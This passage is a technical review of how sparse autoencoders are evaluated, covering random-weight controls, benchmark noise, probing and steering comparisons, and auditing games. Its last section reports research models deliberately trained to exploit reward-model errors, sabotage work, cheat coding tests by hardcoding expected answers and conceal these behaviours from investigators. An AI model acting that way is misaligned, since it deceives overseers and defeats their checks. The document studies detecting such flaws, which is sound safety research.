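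| Minimum similarity to the random start | Size of the learned part | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | up to 1 | 85% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | up to 0.60 | 79% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | up to 0.44 | 73% | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | up to 0.31 | 69% | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen decoder) | 0 | 43% | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Even a learned part of 0.31 closes three quarters of the RAVEL gap between the frozen decoder and the fully trained one. The fully frozen controls are therefore the better test, and they do clearly worse on reconstruction and editing.

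Probing scores hardly change down the table because probing never uses the decoder. Chanin showed this by shuffling the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that every latent activated as before but wrote the wrong direction into the model. Chanin also tested an SAE whose weights were all random, with thresholds set to give the same L0.

| Measure | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | All weights random |
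|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation score | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Explanation and probing scores can't detect a scrambled decoder, so a frozen decoder is a poor control for them. The SAE with a frozen encoder is a more informative control. Only about 30% of its latents had explanation scores above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Its probing score was 0.638, about the same as the 65% that a classifier gets from a single coordinate of the model's activations. The trained SAE scored only 0.08 higher on probing, but that is roughly its whole advantage over having no dictionary.

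The fully random SAE scored lower on every measure, but some of its scores still look decent. A probe using five of its latents reached 74% accuracy. Its explanation score of 0.694 is about what a judge would get on SAEBench's test by always answering that the latent doesn't activate. Someone who didn't know how high a random SAE can score could mistake this one for a mediocre trained SAE.

In other settings, the editing test seems to fail. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 on RAVEL and the frozen controls scored 0.48 to 0.52. An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, because the intended attribute would never change and the other attributes would always stay the same. The trained SAEs scored barely above that, so we can learn little about the controls from the narrow gap between the two.

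Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with frozen ones 30 times on each measure, using three random seeds. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on probing and 20 on editing. With so few seeds, a non-significant difference isn't good evidence that two SAEs are equal. The researchers present the work as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict against SAEs.

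They also conclude that TopK's success with planted features doesn't carry over to language models, because frozen TopK SAEs scored close to trained ones on Gemma-2-2B. But the same experiment gives reason to doubt that these scores are sensitive enough to support that conclusion. TopK SAEs might still recover more of a real model's features than the scores show.

### SAEs trained on random language models

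Another control randomizes the language model rather than the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A random model has learned nothing about language, so its SAE should have no learned concepts to find.

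The random and trained models nevertheless had similar explanation scores in many settings, especially at larger model sizes. At 70 million parameters, the random models scored noticeably lower. Scores fell nearly to chance only in a further control, in which a word's input vector was new random noise each time the word appeared.

A random network can produce explainable latents because its input is already sparse. Any given word is absent from most text. Suppose an input *x* is a sum of a few word directions, written *x* = *Dz*, where *D* holds the directions and *z* is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

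$$Wx = (WD)\,z,$$

which has new directions but the same sparse *z*. An SAE can then find the words again, even though the network has computed nothing useful. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but in small simulations by Heap and colleagues these seemed to preserve the sparse structure or even strengthen it.

The latents did differ in what they responded to. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent spreads its activation over different tokens, using the entropy

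$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's activation that falls on token *t*. A latent that responds only to "file" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to eight different words has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the latents were becoming more abstract. In the random models it stayed low, so most latents probably responded to one token or a few.

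Participants in the LessWrong discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* mostly blamed the scoring method. One pointed out that latents for single tokens are the easiest to explain, because "activates on this word" is a simple and accurate description. Another said it was unsurprising that SAEs would learn features of the data rather than of the model. Participants also recalled that Anthropic had run a similar control in 2023 on a one-layer model. The SAE for the random model had latents for tokens such as "span" and "file", but the researchers couldn't make sense of most of the others.

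Heap and colleagues agree that trained models may contain much more than random ones, and claim only that average explanation scores don't show it. Scores rose with model size in the random models as well as the trained ones. The SAEs also grew with the models, from about 33,000 latents to about 262,000. Heap and colleagues suspect that larger SAEs score higher because their latents are more specific, which makes the text that activates them easier to tell apart from random text. If so, a larger SAE can get higher explanation scores even when the model has learned no concepts to explain.

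### How much the scores vary by chance

A score can pass a test with random weights and still be too noisy to compare two reasonable SAEs. Chanin ran each SAEBench evaluation five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. If the five scores have a standard deviation of *s*, then two SAEs evaluated once each must differ by about 3.9*s* for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

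The table applies these thresholds to the comparison between Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

| Measure | Change with the wider SAE | Smallest reliable difference between single runs |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation score | +0.019 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | −0.034 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | −0.019 | 0.012 |
| RAVEL | +0.010 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | −0.113 | 0.031 |
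| SCR, 500 removed | +0.049 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 removed | −0.044 | 0.083 |

The changes are averages over five runs, so the thresholds understate their precision. But a single TPP run on each SAE could easily give the opposite result. The drop in SCR with ten latents removed is much too large to come from evaluation noise.

The result could still partly reflect luck in training, because the comparison involves only one SAE of each width. To measure this, Chanin trained four Matryoshka designs from three random seeds each. The designs differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes each training step used. For SCR with 20 latents removed, the training seed accounted for 68% of the variation in scores and the design for 15%. Single training runs may be even less representative for wide SAEs, since EleutherAI found that SAEs trained from different seeds share fewer latents as they get wider.

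Only seven of the 34 scores clearly separated the four designs. Four of these were basic measures such as explained variance and the share of live latents. The other three were RAVEL and two scores from a version of sparse probing with many more datasets. On nine scores, a different design came first for each of the three seeds, though this could easily happen by chance.

The four designs could be equally good, so some of the other 27 scores may be accurate even though they didn't separate them. The measures also agreed more when the SAEs differed more, with an average rank correlation of 0.44 across four SAEs with different architectures and sparsity, compared with 0.08 for the similar designs. SAEBench is therefore better suited to finding large differences than small ones.

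### Whether the scores track the truth

A repeatable score might still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked this by rebuilding three of the SAEBench tests on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. For example, a probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active. Chanin trained 35 SAEs, five architectures at seven levels of sparsity, and compared each SAE's scores with how well it had recovered the true features.

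The main measure of recovery pairs each latent direction $w_i$ with a different true feature $v_{m(i)}$, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and takes the average:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\cos\left(w_i, v_{m(i)}\right)\right|.$$

A perfect dictionary has an MCC of 1. The next table shows the rank correlation between each score and the MCC across the 35 SAEs. A correlation of 1 means the score ranks the SAEs in the correct order, and a negative correlation means better SAEs tend to score lower.

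| Test | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with 1, 4 or 16 latents | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| SCR with 10, 100 or 500 removed | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP with 10, 100 or 500 removed | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Sparse probing did best, but its scores saturate. With 16 latents, probes on nearly every trained SAE were more than 99% accurate on single features, although the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. An SAE could therefore represent the true features much better without improving its probing score.

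SCR was informative when the test removed up to 20 latents and misleading when it removed 50 or more. Even when the test removed only ten latents, a dictionary made of the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. One likely reason is that a perfect dictionary needs only one latent for a feature, so the other nine removals mostly damage unrelated features. A worse SAE might spread the feature over ten latents and lose nothing else when the test removes them.

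TPP's correlation was close to zero when ten latents were removed. It became positive when more were removed, but it was at least as high when the test used features that were probably too rare for the SAEs to learn. TPP therefore seems to depend on something other than how well an SAE recovers the tested features.

Chanin saw SCR and TPP decline during longer training, and in the BatchTopK SAEs SCR declined even with only ten latents removed. These declines might in principle mean that the SAEs got worse, because longer training also increases absorption. But the synthetic results show that SCR with many latents removed can fall even as an SAE gets closer to the ground truth.

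SCR's correlation with the truth may also depend on the data. It ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 when Chanin changed how often the planted features occur or how much their strength varies. Each variation involved only five trained SAEs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### Consequences for claims about width

SAEBench's finding that SCR falls with width is weak evidence that wider dictionaries are worse. It is some evidence because the test removed 20 latents, which is within the range where SCR had some relation to the truth. But feature splitting could lower a wide dictionary's score even if it contains many features that the narrow one lacks.

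A flat score is also ambiguous. If two SAEs both score 99% on probing, the test may have reached its ceiling. But the two Gemma Scope SAEs tied at about 76% on the larger set of probing tasks, well below the ceiling, so their tie needs a different explanation. Both may already contain the tested concepts, or the wider SAE's extra latents may represent those concepts no better. Either way, we wouldn't know how many rarer concepts the wider SAE has gained.

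When scores rise with SAE width, each SAE should be compared with a random control of the same width. Korznikov and colleagues note that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance, and a larger dictionary allows more chance matches. Suppose a narrow SAE scores 0.74 on probing and its random control scores 0.64, while a wide SAE scores 0.76 and its control 0.70. The score has risen by 0.02, but the advantage over the control has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.06. Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained SAE in their work on image models, but comparisons between SAEs for language models seldom include this step.

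### What synthetic data leaves out

SynthSAEBench assumes that every feature is a straight direction, so it can't show how SAEs handle curved structures such as those for ages and colours. It also has to rely on guesses about how many features a real model has, how strongly they depend on one another and how they form hierarchies. SynthSAEBench warns that real networks may contain phenomena nobody has thought to include. Explanation scores and RAVEL can't be checked this way, because explanation scores need real text and RAVEL needs a model that can answer questions.

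The benchmark is more informative when an SAE fails than when it succeeds. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue, an architecture that can't recover simple linear features under favourable conditions is unlikely to do better in a language model. An SAE that succeeds could still fail in a real model, which could be harder in ways that the benchmark omits.

These tests have a particular gap in their coverage of rare features. The rarest features in SynthSAEBench appear about once in 2,000 samples, while the concepts people would widen a dictionary to find may appear once in a million tokens or less. The smaller test by Korznikov and colleagues includes features that appear about once in 300,000 samples, and the SAEs missed almost all of the rare ones.

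The 35 SAEs that Chanin compared with the ground truth also all had 4,096 latents, so the correlations show which scores follow the ground truth when architecture and sparsity change, but not whether any score follows it as width grows. Researchers could test that by training SAEs of many widths on the same planted features. One SAE with 4,096 latents takes 15 to 20 minutes to train on a single H100 GPU, so the experiment would take little compute.

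## Detection and steering compared with simpler methods

Researchers can test whether an SAE helps with safety tasks instead of scoring the dictionary itself. Two such tasks are detecting a concept inside a model, for example to catch a harmful request, and changing how the model behaves. Simpler methods exist for both, so researchers can measure what an SAE adds over them.

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts whether a concept is present from a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's activation vector. Researchers fit the weights using labelled examples, such as requests marked harmful or harmless.

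Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs in order to change its output. The usual method is to add a multiple of a direction, which can come from labelled examples or from a latent's decoder.

### SAE probes on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs make better probes when labelled data is poor. They had reason to expect this because an ordinary probe has thousands of weights and can easily fit accidental patterns in a small or messy dataset, while a probe limited to a few meaningful latents has fewer ways to fit them.

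They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they trained sparse probes like SAEBench's, using 16 or 128 latents, and compared them with five standard methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, applied to the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect probe.

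Trying many SAEs and reporting the best test result will make SAEs look good by luck. To avoid this, the researchers simulated a practitioner who picks the method that does best on validation data and then applies it to fresh data. They compared the final results with and without SAE probes among the options. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance.

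SAE probes didn't help under harder conditions either. The researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, but having SAE probes available produced no meaningful average gain in either case. They also flipped up to half of the training labels, and tested probes on eight datasets that differed from the training data, for example because the text was in another language. In these two conditions, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average.

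A latent can be too narrow. One for living rooms identified the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French translations because it didn't activate on the French phrase at all.

SAE width hardly affected probing performance. The researchers first tried all the Gemma Scope SAEs for the chosen layer, then concentrated on widths of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million. Narrower SAEs did very slightly better on average, and a higher L0 helped. The widest SAEs have 64 times as many latents as the narrowest and trained on four times as many tokens, so training them took roughly 250 times as much compute, with no gain in probing. SAEBench later adopted the 113 tasks, which give the most reliable score of those Chanin tested, so noise is unlikely to have masked a large benefit.

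Newer SAE architectures also made little difference to probing. Across eight released between October 2023 and December 2024, all with 16,000 latents, performance improved slightly, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. In a post about the work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers conclude that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

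These results seem to conflict with an earlier Anthropic study, which found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biology-related misuse. That study used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When they switched to the highest activation on 60 of their tasks, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the ordinary probes could also combine information from the whole text, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when the researchers worked harder on the baseline.

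### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on one safety task, detecting when a user's request has a harmful purpose. They wanted a probe that works on kinds of request that weren't in its training data, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training).

They trained probes on 4,046 requests. These included harmful requests with a jailbreak, such as a role-play scenario, and harmless requests that contained harmful text but asked only how many words were in it. They tested the probes on another 3,850 requests from other datasets, which had new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating a text in capitals.

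An ordinary linear probe on the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of request and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit even the training data. A probe with about 20 latents could, and it also worked on new requests of the familiar kinds. It did distinctly worse on unfamiliar kinds, though the researchers had expected a few meaningful latents to carry over to new situations better than a probe using every activation.

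The limit on the number of latents wasn't the only problem. The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, which combine all its active latents. These probes scored 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations for familiar kinds of request, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. The SAE had evidently lost information that mattered mostly for unfamiliar requests, so a test on familiar ones would barely have revealed the loss.

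Smith and colleagues compared ways of training the SAEs. The original Gemma Scope SAEs had not been trained on the chat model's conversations, so the team fine-tuned them on such data and also trained new ones from scratch. Both methods helped by similar amounts, and fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the linear probe. The team did not compare SAEs of different widths, so the study doesn't show whether a larger dictionary would have closed the rest.

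The researchers offer several explanations for the gap. The SAE may have failed to learn the relevant concepts, in which case more latents might help. Or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, nor any simple combination of a few concepts that amounts to it. In that case, even a perfect SAE of any width would lack a small set of latents that captures harmful intent.

The team gave basic SAE research a lower priority because of the study and other groups' negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. They still considered SAEs useful for some purposes, such as investigating mysterious failures, but thought the field had probably over-invested in them. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods.

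### Steering towards 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on detection and steering. It used two layers in each of two chat-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and sampled 500 concepts for each layer. The concepts were automated descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so in principle the SAE had a latent for each one.

For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples, half of them containing the concept. The detection test also included near misses, in which a related word appears in a different sense. In the steering test, the model followed an ordinary instruction while the researchers steered it towards the concept. A judge model then gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for the presence of the concept (*C*), following the instruction (*I*) and fluency (*F*). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

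$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}}.$$

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. The score is 0 if any mark is 0, as happens when steering is so strong that the model stops following instructions.

The table gives averages over the four layers. Difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both detection and steering from labelled examples. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small number of added weights.

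| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not applicable | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

Poor descriptions explain much of the SAEs' weakness in detection. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples instead of the descriptions to find the best latent, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionaries often contained a latent that tracked the concept, but its description did not match it. A classifier that counted words still did about as well as the latents chosen with labelled examples.

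Choosing latents with labelled examples did not improve steering, though. The linear probe also detected concepts very well but steered worse than the SAEs. Evidently, a direction that is good for detecting a concept can be poor for producing it.

Wu and colleagues used one SAE width per model, about 16,000 latents for the smaller model and 131,000 for the larger. Despite this eightfold difference in width, the average SAE steering score was almost the same, 0.164 on the smaller model and 0.166 on the larger. Prompting improved from 0.71 to 1.07. The model and the layers changed along with the width, so we can't isolate the effect of width.

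### Whether explanation scores predict steering

If SAEs with higher explanation scores also steer better, researchers could use those scores to choose between SAEs. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this by training 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three language models, five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They computed each SAE's explanation score with SAEBench's method and its steering score with AxBench's method on 100 of its latents.

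They then compared the SAEs two at a time. A pair counts as concordant if the SAE with the higher explanation score also steers better, and as discordant if it steers worse. Leaving aside ties, Kendall's rank correlation is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} - \text{discordant pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Across the 90 SAEs, the correlation between explanation quality and steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means the better-explained SAE steered better in about 65% of the 4,005 pairs, compared with 50% by chance. We would expect some correlation from the set-up alone, because the judge checks the steered text against the latent's description, so a latent with a wrong description is unlikely to score well.

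Some of these pairs come from different language models, and a researcher studying one model doesn't face that choice. Within a single model, the correlation was 0.22 for Gemma-2-2B, 0.31 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.46 for Qwen-2.5-3B. It also varied with sparsity:

| Approximate L0 | Correlation between explanation and steering |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
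| 820 | −0.05 |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, and only the first correlation is clearly different from zero. Explanation scores may be a reasonable guide for very sparse SAEs, but there is little evidence that they help with dense ones.

For steering, choosing good latents mattered more than choosing an SAE with high explanation scores. Wang and colleagues measured how much amplifying each latent changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, and steered with the latents that changed it most. Steering scores were on average 53% higher than with the best earlier selection method. With these latents, the correlation between steering scores and explanation scores fell to about zero and was sometimes negative. Anyone steering a model therefore has reason to test individual latents, whatever the SAE's average explanation score.

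SAEBench found that wider SAEs tend to get higher explanation scores. All 90 SAEs in this study had about 16,000 latents, so we can't use its results to determine whether that increase also improves steering.

### Better results with better labels

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because it relied on automated descriptions. They labelled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They gave a latent a tag as its label if it activated often in posts with that tag and seldom in others. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with little direct effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches for each site.

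With these latents, SAEs steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline at several sites, but less well overall than prompting. The SAEs were nearly as good as prompting at getting the concept into the text, so much of the remaining gap came from fluency or following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model and think it is more useful for research than for deployed products.

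Part of the improvement probably comes from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old. The method also keeps only the latents that best match a tag, whereas AxBench sampled concepts from the dictionary at random. When Jørgensen and Hansen repeated the test with randomly chosen latents and the original descriptions, they got results close to AxBench's, so the different selection and labels seem to explain the gain.

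The SAEs had 131,000 latents, the same as AxBench's for this model, so width doesn't explain the difference. Making the SAEs sparser or denser also had little effect. Some of the value of existing dictionaries had gone unused because nobody knew which latents to pick. However, picking them took labelled data, which could also be used to train a probe or fine-tune the model.

### Concepts nobody thought to label

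All these comparisons use concepts that someone has already named. A probe is trained on labels for the concept, so it should beat an SAE, which is trained without labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their supervised methods require the concepts to be known in advance. An SAE could justify the compute used to train it by revealing a concept that nobody thought to look for.

Labels for known concepts are also cheap. Wu and colleagues put the cost of 144 training examples for one concept at about $0.008, or roughly $130 for 16,000 concepts. Saving money on labels is therefore a weak reason to train an SAE, and the case for training one has to rest on discovering concepts that aren't already known.

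There is some evidence that SAEs help with discovery. While preparing their data on harmful requests, Smith and colleagues found that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless examples responded to question marks. All the questions in the data were harmless, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They removed this and other formatting differences before running their experiments. This cleanup probably helped the ordinary probe as well, so their comparison doesn't measure the benefit of using SAEs to improve the data.

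Kantamneni and colleagues found two similar cases. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, the best latent was one that responded mainly to full stops, because the AI texts were more likely to end with one. In CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a latent for ungrammatical text activated on sentences that CoLA labels grammatical, such as "He will can go". The researchers had three language models label 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority label differed from CoLA's for 25% of them.

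On the mislabelled sentences, this one latent was more accurate than logistic regression, which had learned from the faulty labels. The two were about equally accurate over all sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

Simpler methods could have found these problems too. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their ordinary probe for AI-written text over more than 2.5 million tokens of other writing and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation. Their ordinary probe for grammar also flagged mislabelled sentences in CoLA. But they ran these checks after learning from the SAE what to look for, and a pattern is easier to notice when you already know it is there. Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed the question marks using only linear probes.

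A fair test would have one group search with an SAE and another with simpler tools, with neither group knowing the answer, as in audits where the flaw is unknown. The discoveries above are also limited because, in each case, the researchers already had two labelled groups of text and looked for latents that differed between them. The differences surprised them, but they already knew which texts to compare.

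Discovery is also where width is most likely to help, because wider dictionaries cover rarer concepts. The CoLA latent came from an SAE with a million latents. That is only one example, though, and none of these studies counted the unexpected findings from dictionaries of different widths.

### The argument over proxy tasks

By December 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team had turned its doubts about SAEs into a general policy. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* describes the team's shift away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. The team now prefers to work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and to measure progress on proxy tasks, which are concrete stand-ins for those problems that give clear results on today's models. One such task is detecting harmful requests that use unfamiliar jailbreaks.

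The post also advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading a model's written reasoning, and to develop new methods only when those fail. Under this policy, a team would train a wider SAE only after finding a task on which simpler methods, and presumably existing SAEs, fail.

One commenter on the post objects that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how mechanics and evolution would change the world. The policy partly allows for this by permitting curiosity-driven projects, provided that researchers limit the time they spend exploring and then test what they find on a proxy task. That may still be too strict for an idea that takes decades to prove useful. But the objection supports work on new theories more than it supports larger dictionaries, since widening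 an SAE extends a method whose results researchers can already test.

Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that the policy selects for research that beats the baseline, whether or not it produces understanding. Interpretability methods require extra resources, yet they have to compete with methods that don't use the model's internals. For example, the linear probe for harmful requests is almost perfectly accurate but doesn't explain how the model recognises harm.

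Someone who values understanding for its own sake could therefore reasonably continue with SAEs even if a probe outperforms them, but would still need other evidence that a million latents give more understanding than 16,000. A test in which people have to find something unknown could provide that evidence.

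## Finding hidden problems in models

In an audit, investigators look for a flaw in a model without knowing what it is. Audits come closer than the other tests to measuring decision value, because a tool gets credit only if it leads its users to a correct conclusion they would otherwise have missed. Probing and steering tests can't show this, since they start from a concept someone has already named.

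### How an auditing game works

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's flaws, so researchers plant a flaw themselves. One group trains a model to misbehave in a specific way and to hide it. Investigators who don't know the flaw then examine the model and report what they think it is. If they succeed in 30 of 100 attempts by chatting with the model, and in 45 of 100 when they also have a tool, the tool raises their success rate by 15 percentage points.

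A person can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Language-model agents can start each run without that knowledge, so researchers use them to repeat an audit hundreds of times with different tools. The results then depend partly on how well the agent uses each tool.

If every model in a test has a flaw, the test can't measure how often investigators would wrongly flag a harmless one. Anthropic's 2026 test of its own pre-release audit used five models, two of them harmless. The other three had learned to sabotage work when used inside the company, for example by deleting data or breaking code. A human auditor and an automated agent had to identify which models would sabotage work.

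### Anthropic's 2025 game

In 2025, Anthropic ran a blind auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits errors in reward models. Developers use a reward model to score a chatbot's answers during training, so the chatbot can learn bad habits from the reward model's errors. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), Haiku was first trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 reward-model biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. It then learned to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. To win, investigators had to find the motive behind all these behaviors, not just a symptom such as chocolate in a strange recipe.

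*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams with different levels of access investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective. Access to the training data was crucial, and SAEs seem to have helped mainly by leading investigators to that data. When automated agents later replayed the game, they could succeed with an SAE trained on text that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that SAEs may have been a complicated way to search the training data by meaning.

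A simple text search can work too. In a 2026 version of the game, agents that could search only the pretraining text often looked for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that could also search data from later training stages did worse, because they spent most of their time searching that later data.

The comparison between SAEs suggests that whether an audit succeeds can depend on the text the SAE was trained on, as well as its width. But an auditor who doesn't know what the flaw is may not know which text to include.

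Spending more compute on the investigation also helped. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the game 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent attempts with a 13% chance each would include at least one success 43% of the time, so pooling many runs probably lost some correct answers, or the runs tended to make the same mistakes.

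### AuditBench

Testing a tool on a single planted flaw can't show whether it works in general. AuditBench has 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is inventing citations about AI safety. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained two models on documents describing it and two on conversations demonstrating it.

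Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to confess. Before this training, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. The milder of two kinds of training against confession only showed the models examples of answers that reveal nothing, while the stricter kind also penalised confessions. They reported in March 2026 that the stricter kind cut both rates to about 2% or less in the benchmark's original release.

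The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model it is auditing, and in most conditions it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeds if a language model judges any of them correct. The researchers ran 16 audits per model with each tool, so each single-tool row of the table covers 896 audits.

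| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Direct use of prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |

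The best three tools work through the model's inputs and outputs, not its internals. They use prefilling, which writes the first words of the model's answer for it; user sampling, in which the model writes the user's next message; and text completion, in which it continues raw text outside any conversation. These techniques added nothing when the agent used them by itself, but they helped a lot when a second language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and ran them all.

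SAEs helped little on any type of model. The SAE tool showed the agent the 50 most active latents at each token of 50 standard prompts, after filtering out those that seemed meaningless or purely grammatical. Goodfire had trained the SAE for the original Llama model, which did not have the planted behaviours.

Other internal methods did better on some models. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, were among the most useful. On document-trained models with the milder training against confession, the five internal methods, including SAEs, had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. The difference almost disappeared on similar models trained on conversations. On models with the stricter training, internal methods lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points on average.

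SAEs did help in some cases. One model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discusses specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 audits with chat alone and in eight of 16 with the SAE, which showed active latents for AI governance and criticism of government. However, it succeeded in 14 audits with activation oracles, and in 15 with prefilling or text completion using generated prompts.

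In another case, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the answers the tests expected. The SAE showed active latents for competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A wider dictionary wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the agent had already seen a relevant latent and failed to interpret it.

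Fixed prompts can also miss behaviour that needs a trigger. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. No internal method helped the agent find this behaviour. User sampling with generated prompts revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 audits on the models with the milder training. It worked because the models wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. An SAE of any width would probably have missed the behaviour if no standard prompt activated the relevant latent.

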